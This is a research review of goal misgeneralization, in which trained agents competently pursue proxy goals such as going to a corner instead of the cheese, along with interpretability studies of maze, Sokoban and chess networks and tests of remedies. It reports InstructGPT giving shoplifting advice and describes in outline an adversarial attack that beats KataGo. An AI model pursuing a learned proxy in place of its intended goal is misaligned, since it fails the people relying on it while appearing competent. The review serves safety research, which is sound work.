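In the last game, keys and chests, the proxy never matched the intended goal perfectly, even in training. The agent walks through a maze picking up keys. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent gets a reward. It gets no reward for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

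Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. Each key opens one chest, so the agent needs every key to open as many chests as possible. If a test maze has six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. In mazes like this, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it may have learned this objective because keys appear more often than rewards.

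This failure can be mild. An agent that gathers every key and then opens every chest still gets the full reward, but later. In training, the value of a reward shrank by a factor of 0.999 for each step of delay, so a detour of 100 steps would reduce the value of the last chest by about a tenth. Sometimes the agent lost the reward altogether. The game displays the keys an agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. This behaviour fits the goal of getting keys well, though an onlooker could easily think the agent was stuck.

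### A misleading partner and a needless question

In 2022, Shah and colleagues added examples in which the change after training came about in other ways. The language models in that work are several generations old.

One example uses an agent that another team had built for a three-dimensional world with coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order often moved through the world too, then left at a random point. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

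At test time, the agent met a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. It followed this partner skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing reward. It could observe its past rewards, so it could in principle have noticed the losses and tried other orders. The reward was correct, since the agent had only ever gained it for its own correct visits. But training had also included a side task of predicting the partner's relative position, which directed the network's attention to the partner.

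The researchers also produced a capability failure in this agent by turning its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing or moving at random usually brings a reward of 0 or 1 in this world, while following the wrong partner brings a substantial negative reward. This is a rare direct comparison of the two failures in one agent, and the competent failure was clearly worse. The size of the gap depends on the scoring, though, and there is no gap in CoinRun because nothing there subtracts points.

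In another example, the agent's own success changed its situation. The agent moves on a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and a shield destroys a monster that runs into the agent but is used up in the process. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, then ran it for 200 steps.

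After the first 25 steps, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept picking up shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It did shift somewhat toward apples, so its goal was only partly wrong. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes, presumably because it had met enough situations without monsters.

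The language-model example involves no reward and no further training. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, received a prompt with ten sample dialogues about simple sums. Each sum contained two unknowns, written as letters, and the computer asked for the value of each before giving the answer. Gopher then faced new sums with zero to three unknowns. It handled one and three unknowns correctly, but with none it tended to ask a redundant question. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, for instance, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user answered.

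The prompt instructed Gopher to give the value once all the variables were known, and the model could clearly do the arithmetic. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, as happened in every sample dialogue. The harm is trivial, but the case suggests that the same pattern can arise when a system learns a task from a few examples.

Shah and colleagues were less sure about InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred such an answer, in which case the model was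 doing what training had rewarded. One of its developers guessed that the ratings on such questions had been quite inconsistent. The diagnosis depends on what the training feedback favoured, which is easier to establish in a small game.

### Whether the designers built the failure in

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the researchers can hardly blame the agent for learning to reach the right-hand end instead of the coin. If the coin is always at that end during training, both goals fit equally well, and the agent has no way to tell which one is intended.

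Koch, Langosco and colleagues accept most of this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 version of the work. They grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but reply that this is exactly the problem, since more realistic environments are also likely to contain such proxies. The experiments show that a correct reward and good performance in training don't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, and aren't meant to show that the agents learned badly.

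The history of CoinRun supports this reply. The researchers who demonstrated the failure didn't choose where the coin lies in training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with new levels, and that version already contained the ambiguity, because the coin was at the far right of every level. jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published for a different purpose. It too ignored moved coins, except when it ran into them by accident.

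The objection applies fully to the corner maze, where Langosco and colleagues fixed the position of the cheese. It applies less well to keys and chests or to the monsters, where training did contain evidence about the intended goal. The agents got rewards for chests and apples and never for keys or shields alone. They still learned to favour the proxy because it worked well enough under the training conditions.

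The experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen in trained networks and that, in these games, it isn't the result of one unlucky training run. The behaviour appeared across ten seeds, and Shah and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun result with ten seeds of their own and a different algorithm. But a new seed only repeats the same training from a different starting point, so we can conclude that this set-up reliably produces the failure, but we don't know how many other set-ups would.

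Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and that these examples therefore provide little information about how likely it is in practice. People noticed the other cases because something had gone wrong, so those cases don't provide a failure rate either. Shah and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. They interpret the classifier as having the goal of detecting rulers. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about such cases, because skill and goal are hard to separate in a system that only labels images.

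Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the rate of goal misgeneralization by varying, at test time, the features that stayed fixed during training and estimating what fraction of them lead to it. To compare that rate with the rate of incompetent failure, a study would also have to count the changes that destroy the agent's skill. The game experiments can't provide this comparison because the researchers chose most of the changes to demonstrate a particular failure. For example, moving the coin barely affects the agent's skill, while turning its view upside down or altering the contrast directly impairs it.

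## What was found inside the maze agent

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show why it goes to the wrong place. Its network may contain something like a goal, a represented target that other parts of the network use to choose actions. Or it may contain many small rules that together lead the agent there without representing any target. The optimistic argument assumes the second possibility, that trained policies are bundles of local rules.

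Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. This agent had trained with the cheese in a region of 5 by 5 squares at the upper right. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture.

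### One network, two destinations

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. Mini and colleagues selected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, leaving out those with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the others, it usually headed for the corner but occasionally went to neither.

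The researchers then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze. They used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each of these three distances grew. Using all three, the researchers predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". That removes a little over a third of the wrong guesses, so the agent's choice isn't random, but much of it remains unexplained.

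The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy drops to 75.9%. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), an online post in which the same team first described the work, gives an example. In one maze, the agent makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese near the corner, but in another it doesn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

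The effect of straight-line distance from the fork is more surprising, because the agent can't walk through walls. An agent that weighed the reward against the time needed to fetch it would respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the agent partly by looking close. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Dropping the measure lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the measure had no effect in several related networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with larger or smaller regions.

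"Go to the corner" is therefore too simple a description of this agent's behavioural objective. A commenter on the online post points out that this objective wouldn't earn the reward in training, because an agent that reaches the 5 by 5 region still has to find the cheese inside it.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Each convolutional layer outputs a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that corresponds roughly to the layout of the picture. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with positive values where the cheese was. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it.

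To test whether such a patch influences the agent's moves, the researchers ran the network on one maze but overwrote the 11 channels with activations recorded in another. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it was in the recorded maze.

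Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the agent's choice mostly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

A broader measurement gave a smaller contrast. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and by 0.88% with it in the same place. Swapping 11 other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. The researchers found this contrast somewhat weaker than they would have expected if the original 11 channels carried only the cheese's location. However, an average over all squares can hide a large change at a single important fork.

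The researchers also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding spot in the maze. This worked best for spots near the route to the upper right corner. One researcher guessed that, in the largest mazes, edits to about 11 activations would send the agent to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

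In another edit, the researchers recorded all 32,768 activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. They then subtracted the difference, which they call a cheese vector, at every step as the agent moved. The agent mostly ignored the cheese and went to the upper right. When they instead added random numbers of similar size, its behaviour became somewhat incoherent. The same network could therefore produce something like either kind of failure, depending on whether the edit removed specific information or scrambled everything.

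### Channels that point the wrong way

The cheese-tracking channels mark the cheese even when it is far from the corner, so they don't explain why the agent walks away from it. Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked for the cause nearer the network's output. Betley compared two mazes that differed by one wall, which made the path to the cheese lead up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels with very different activations in the two mazes.

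When the activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer add up to a large number, the agent goes up. Betley collected forks where the sum exceeded 30. When the cheese was inside its training region, it was up from the fork in 99.5% of cases, and the agent almost always went up. When the cheese was outside that region, the agent still went up in 95% of cases, although the way up led to the corner in only 61%. Channel 73 works in nearly the same way for going right.

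Both channels predicted the cheese's location very well in training and poorly elsewhere, but the later layers kept using them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the forks in the training-like mazes were closer to the cheese and Betley didn't correct for this.

Betley then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up seldom helps. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The channel therefore helps cause the failure, but it isn't the whole cause, since the edited agent still missed the cheese almost half the time. The edited agent also missed the cheese in 3.5% of mazes where the original agent had found it.

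From this, Betley proposed a simple account of the network. Many components each respond to a feature of the picture and push the agent toward a particular move. The last layers add up the pushes, and the agent goes to the cheese or the corner depending on which total is larger. Betley's "wild guess" about how the conflict arose is that the agent first learned to go to the corner and then to the cheese, and that some of the old habit remained because training stopped improving the agent once it always succeeded.

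### A goal, a belief or a set of rules

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, each active in certain contexts. They worked from shard theory, the view that training builds up many separate influences on an agent's decisions, each of which becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward. This would explain why cheese attracts the agent more strongly near the corner, the only place where it had received reward for reaching cheese.

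A reader of the online post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation. It might only store the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If you convince someone who wants cheese that it is in a different room, they will walk there, but you haven't changed what they want.

Several results fit the belief reading. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it does nothing, as expected if the agent can already see the cheese. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In a different maze network, studied in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), simple classifiers could tell from the activations whether there was cheese at a given position, with about 99% accuracy. They did equally well on the output of the first layer, which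 has barely begun to process the picture. Finding the cheese's location inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the network has a goal of reaching it.

The researchers replied that any motivation must be made of parts that look like mere record-keeping when examined one at a time. They added that the cheese-tracking channels aren't interchangeable, because each seems to make the agent more likely to seek cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42, for example, affects the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

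The 11 channels mark the cheese's position correctly, so a mistaken belief about that position can't be the full explanation. One could describe channel 121 as holding a false belief about which direction the cheese is in, or equally as a rule for going up when certain patterns appear. Betley's account in terms of pushes doesn't require beliefs or goals, but a reader pointed out that it is essentially the picture shard theory gives. The two accounts may differ only in whether they name the parts or the groups those parts form.

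Further experiments could still help show whether the agent has a goal or only rules. If it has a goal, it should reach the same target by another route when its usual one is blocked. Testing this would require mazes with loops, because the existing ones offer only one route. A goal should also produce consistent choices between objects, which is relevant to the newly trained maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the agent has only rules, the pushes should continue after they stop leading anywhere, as when the CoinRun agent walked on through the end wall. Betley noticed that the software places walls and corridors in a very regular pattern, and wondered whether a clean "go up" channel would exist in less regular mazes.

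To test whether the agent has a belief about where the cheese is, researchers could plant a false cheese location in the network and check whether everything that depends on the location changes together, including the critic's estimate of future reward. They could also check whether the network represents moves the agent has not yet made, which it would need to do if it plans but not if it only reacts to the current picture.

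### Plans made of local rules

Researchers have found such plans in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

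Researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps.

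To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused and the long route as the one to start on. When they altered the last of the network's three main layers, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases. In levels with a short and a long route for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of cases. Random alterations of similar size produced these results in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

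*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. Certain channels represent directions, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. Small filters start a path next to each box and each target, then extend it one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

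Each of these operations is a local rule that looks at a few neighbouring squares. Together they search for a route, and the agent solves puzzles about as well as systems designed for planning. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a real example of a mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues described in theory in 2019.

The agent's internal standard also differs slightly from the reward, though the difference is harmless here. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, but its path channels don't represent a plan's length. It usually chooses shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

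The same network can also lose its skill. It trained on 10-by-10 boards and fails on a 16-by-16 zigzag level. Multiplying the strength of its path-extending filters by 1.2 let it solve that level, and multiplying by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 one. Its rules for finding a route were still right, but the signal was too weak to sustain a long path. These results may not extend to other kinds of agent, because this network's grid of activations matches the board square by square. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

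Planning and simpler habits compete in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose policy network can choose a strong move without any external search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network represents moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the seventh only faintly. It also considers alternative sequences. How much it looks ahead depends strongly on the type of position, so it doesn't seem to apply one general method everywhere.

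The network can find a winning move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the final output was a different move. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead mechanism was working normally. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

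Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To check whether the training objective was at fault, they ran the search that generates the network's training targets, and it favoured the winning move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The part of the network that estimates who will win also rated the position after the winning move higher in 97.0%. As in CoinRun, the network's evaluations did not match its choice of moves, though here the evaluations were usually right.

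Language models may have a related weakness. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the move sequences that models consider in their written reasoning during a game, and reports that the models don't act on the deeper parts of their search.

The maze agent partly supports the optimistic premise, since Betley traced some of its behaviour to components that do little more than push it in one direction. But the argument also depends on such rules becoming incompetent outside training, and in this agent they mostly didn't. Corridors and walls look the same wherever the cheese is, so these components still got the agent through unfamiliar mazes to the corner. In Sokoban, local rules even produce plans, though they can also break down, as on the zigzag level. We therefore can't predict which way a policy will fail just from knowing that it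 consists of local rules.

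## What decides whether the skill or the goal gives way

A policy built from local rules can fail either way, so which failure occurs must depend on its training and on what changes afterwards. Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skill. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterwards, because otherwise a policy that did well in training would have no wrong goal to pursue.

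The first condition depends on what varied in training as well as how much. The CoinRun agents trained with widely varied platforms and monsters, but the coin was always in the same place. Skill should survive changes to the things that varied, while the intended goal should survive only if the target moved independently of its proxies.

### Three changes to one maze

Suppose a mouse is trained in small mazes, and then someone changes one thing. During training, the walls differ from maze to maze, but the cheese is always in the top left corner, and the mouse earns a point for reaching the cheese. It sees the maze from above and moves one square at a time. Its policy has no memory, so it reacts only to the current picture.

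| What changes | Effect on the policy | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and floor swap colours | It takes walls for corridors | Capability failure |
| Every move goes the opposite way | It picks moves that no longer work | Capability failure |
| The cheese is somewhere else | It can still find its way to any square | Goal misgeneralization |

In the second case, the policy still picks the move that used to lead towards the corner. The mouse backs away along the corridor until it meets a wall and stays there, repeating the same move. A policy with memory might adapt to the reversal, and one trained with both kinds of controls probably would.

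The game experiments fit the first and third predictions. Changing the contrast or turning the view upside down made agents incompetent, while moving the coin or the cheese left their skill intact. But the kind of change is only a rough guide to whether the skill or the goal fails. When Langosco and colleagues replaced a yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line, they changed only how things looked, and the agent still crossed the maze competently. The walls looked the same as before, so the change affected which target the agent chose but not its ability to get there.

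A wrong goal can also look like a lack of skill. In one level shown by Armstrong and colleagues, the coin lies near some monsters. The standard agent stays on the left and never approaches, which looks like incompetence. The agent they had retrained to seek the coin jumps straight to it, because touching the coin ends the level before the monsters get near. An agent trying to go right has to get past the monsters, so the level is harder for it.

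*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, defines the third kind of shift precisely. In some levels, such as when the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on these levels can never teach a policy to drop the proxy. In a "distinguishing" level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount, C. The dangerous shift is from training with few distinguishing levels to later conditions with many.

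Friedl and colleagues proved that training can produce a skilled agent with the wrong goal, but they assumed that the right and wrong goals matched perfectly in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a near match is enough if training stops slightly short of perfection, as it does in practice. For example, suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best average score. If the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, so training may stop there. If the cheese is away from the corner in all later mazes, the same policy can fall more than 0.5 short of the best score. Like the earlier proof, this shows only that the failure is possible.

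### Whether brittle rules lose their skill

The optimistic argument depends on brittle rules becoming incompetent after a shift. Memorised sequences of moves fail this way, since moving a single wall can make them useless, but they come from narrow training. Programs that play the board game Go are a harder test because they train on huge numbers of varied positions.

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues described an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It won most of their games, even though it lost easily to amateur players. Its best-known method gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a threat that KataGo misjudges until it is too late. Human players later beat KataGo with the same method. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack,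 repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

Nothing suggests that KataGo had stopped trying to win, so this was a failure of skill. It shows that even very broad training can leave gaps in a policy's skill. But the gap is narrow, since KataGo plays superbly outside it and ordinary opponents had not exposed it. The attacks therefore support only the premise that skill can fail in places a determined opponent can find, which is weaker than the premise the optimists need.

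### What an agent must know to stay competent

Two theorems address the premise more generally. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know to keep doing well after many different shifts. They measured performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible score under the same conditions. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. Someone who has one can predict what will happen if they change a variable, as well as what tends to occur together.

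Their theorem covers an agent that makes a single decision, knows which shift has occurred, and has low regret after every "local" shift and every random mixture of local shifts. A local shift alters one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others. For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. The model is exact if regret is zero, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

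The proof relies on finding the points where the agent's decision switches. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prescribing a drug scores 3 points more than withholding it if a patient has had the treatment, and 1 point less if not. If a patient has had the treatment with probability p, prescribing is better when 3p is greater than 1 − p, so a doctor with no regret switches at p = ¼. An onlooker who sees only this switching point learns that the gain is three times the loss. With enough switching points, the onlooker can work out the whole model.

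Richens and Everitt also showed the reverse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after a shift, for any goal involving the same variables. Their theorem doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's decision changes its surroundings, such as CoinRun and the mazes, but they expect that it can be extended.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that do change their surroundings. These agents receive a goal as an instruction, such as reaching several states in a given order. The number of steps in the instruction is its depth. Some instructions offer a choice. For instance, a maintenance robot may be told either to repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. A competent robot picks the option more likely to succeed, so an observer can learn something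 about each option's chance of success from its choice.

From such choices, an onlooker can estimate P, the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. If the agent can handle instructions up to depth n, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, then the estimate satisfies:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

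For an event with P = 0.5, an agent that never falls short at depth 51 gives an error of at most √(0.5 / 50), or 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises only to 0.14. So even an agent that often fails must contain quite an accurate model if its tasks are long enough. But Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent seeks only the immediate result of its next action, its policy need not contain any information about these probabilities.

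They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some instructions, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer instructions.

"World model" has a looser meaning here than in the work of Bush and colleagues, who found plans inside a Sokoban agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that even an action policy can count as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues show that the policy's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

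For policies made of simple rules, the theorems partly support the optimists. If the rules together contain too little information about how the environment works, the policy has to fail somewhere across a wide range of shifts or long tasks. But the theorems require only that the policy as a whole contain this information, in whatever form. The Sokoban network's small local rules, for instance, together contain a good deal of information about what the moves do.

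High regret, like low reward, doesn't show how a policy fails. A policy without enough knowledge might get stuck or skilfully reach the wrong place.

The question is most open for shifts that move only the target. Richens and Everitt include moving an object among the shifts their agent must handle. A CoinRun agent that ignores a moved coin has high regret as a coin collector, so the theorem doesn't apply to it in that role. It might still have low regret at getting to the right. If the theorem extends to such games, the agent would then need to know about whatever affects its progress to the right, but not about the coin, which is what its designers cared about.

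The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by assumption, because the agent is given its goal as an input and is defined as competent at pursuing it. The theorem can't show whether an agent that had to learn its goal from rewards would learn the intended one. And since an accurate world model can be used to pursue any goal, finding such a model inside a policy doesn't show which goal the policy pursues.

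### What maze agents prefer when the target is missing

The second condition requires a proxy to exist, but usually there are many. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young studied which ones agents adopt. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes. Some agents trained on one target and others on two in succession, with 3 million steps per target. For 190 agents, the training mazes also contained a second object that had no effect on reward.

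Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some in a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach. Each agent met each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 episodes. In almost all of these mazes, training had given the agent no reason to prefer either object.

If the agents had behaved erratically, their choices would have had little pattern. To check for a pattern, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. With a 200-point difference, the agent should choose the higher-scoring object 76% of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

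Scores calculated from three-quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. So most of the agents' choices fit a consistent ranking. This counts against the view that learned behaviour becomes disordered as soon as the familiar target is gone, though it doesn't mean that a network contains a ranking.

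The figure covers only which object an agent preferred, not how often it reached either one. Episodes ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object, and Brown and Young don't report how often this happened. They do write that agents "typically don't pursue most objects", and the average object scored below the option of reaching nothing. An agent that reached neither object might have been stuck, which would be a capability failure, or it might have moved about competently with nothing to seek, which doesn't fit either kind of failure well. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the agents' preferences were consistent, but weak evidence about how often they remained competent.

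Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects. But one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, so the particular shape mattered too. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour in a similar maze. The two groups used different networks and objects, and their differing results suggest that we shouldn't expect one general rule for which features agents will prefer.

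Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought blue objects and diamonds, even though neither had earned any reward in the second stage. When the two targets shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses.

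Brown and Young explain these results with a method they call latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, each representing how much the agent values one colour or shape. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The predicted chance that the agent reaches that object rather than nothing is e^v / (1 + e^v). The method then simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers in whichever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its target. Some features gain value faster than others, and a gain for one can also raise the value of another.

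Each stage raises the target's value to roughly a fixed level and then stops. Suppose, for simplicity, that this level is 1.4, all features start at 0 and learn equally fast, and learning about one feature doesn't change the value of another. Training on red diamonds gives 0.7 to red and 0.7 to diamonds. A red cross is then worth 0.7, so the second stage adds only another 0.7, half to red and half to crosses. Red ends at 1.05, diamonds stay at 0.7, and crosses reach 0.35, half of what they would have gained without the first stage. The old goal survives because the second stage doesn't lower its value, and the new one stays weak because red already supplies part of the target's value.

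The full method uses 57 shared settings, which Brown and Young fitted to data from all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither. Because these figures come from agents used in the fitting, a fairer test held back a quarter of the training histories. The average prediction error, measured as the divergence between predicted and actual outcomes, was then 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. The error was 0.207 for a version that used only the last training stage and 0.155 for one that ignored the order of the stages, so order seems to matter less than what the agent has trained on overall.

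This is the closest anyone has come to predicting which wrong goal an agent will learn. But Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one kind of network and one kind of maze, in which an object's value divides neatly into a colour and a shape. The intended goals of real systems rarely have such clearly separate parts.

### Which failure each remedy reduces

More varied training can reduce either failure, depending on what varies. Varying layouts and obstacles helps preserve the agent's skill, while moving the target helps it learn the right goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped a great deal, but the share needed differs between games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary training on three small maze games. In two of them, one where cheese usually lay in a corner and one with keys and chests, agents learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of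 the training mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

Designers may not know which proxy to worry about, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to find useful levels automatically, without being told the proxy. In minimax-regret training, one part of the system chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't, so the system keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to seek it.

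In theory, training an agent to minimize its worst-case regret prevents both failures. An agent that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels, at least if it can see the whole level. It can't often get stuck or pursue a proxy goal that hurts its score, since either would raise its regret. Earlier advocates of the method recommended it mainly for making skill more robust.

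In practice it helped but wasn't fully reliable. All the versions Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested learned the right goal in the corner game when 1% of the original training mazes were distinguishing. The best version did so in all three games even at 0.001%, the lowest nonzero share they tried. But that version used the exact best score for each level, which nobody would know in a complex environment. A practical version estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved on that level, and this went badly wrong in the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so their estimated regret there was small and the system neglected the levels they most needed. One version then did worse than ordinary training.

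The method also requires correct rewards in the rare levels. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to do without them. They trained an agent in mazes with cheese near the upper right corner, then showed recordings of its behaviour to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now several generations old. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's response included the point that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and had GPT-4 compare pairs of recordings. They built a new reward from its preferences and used it for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes.

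The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and did about as well as the standard agent for three others. It still scored the maximum in the training mazes, so the remedy improved its goal without visibly reducing its skill. The remedy didn't help when the region was a single square. This makes sense, because a reward that favours cheese over corners can't change much if the cheese is always in the corner during training.

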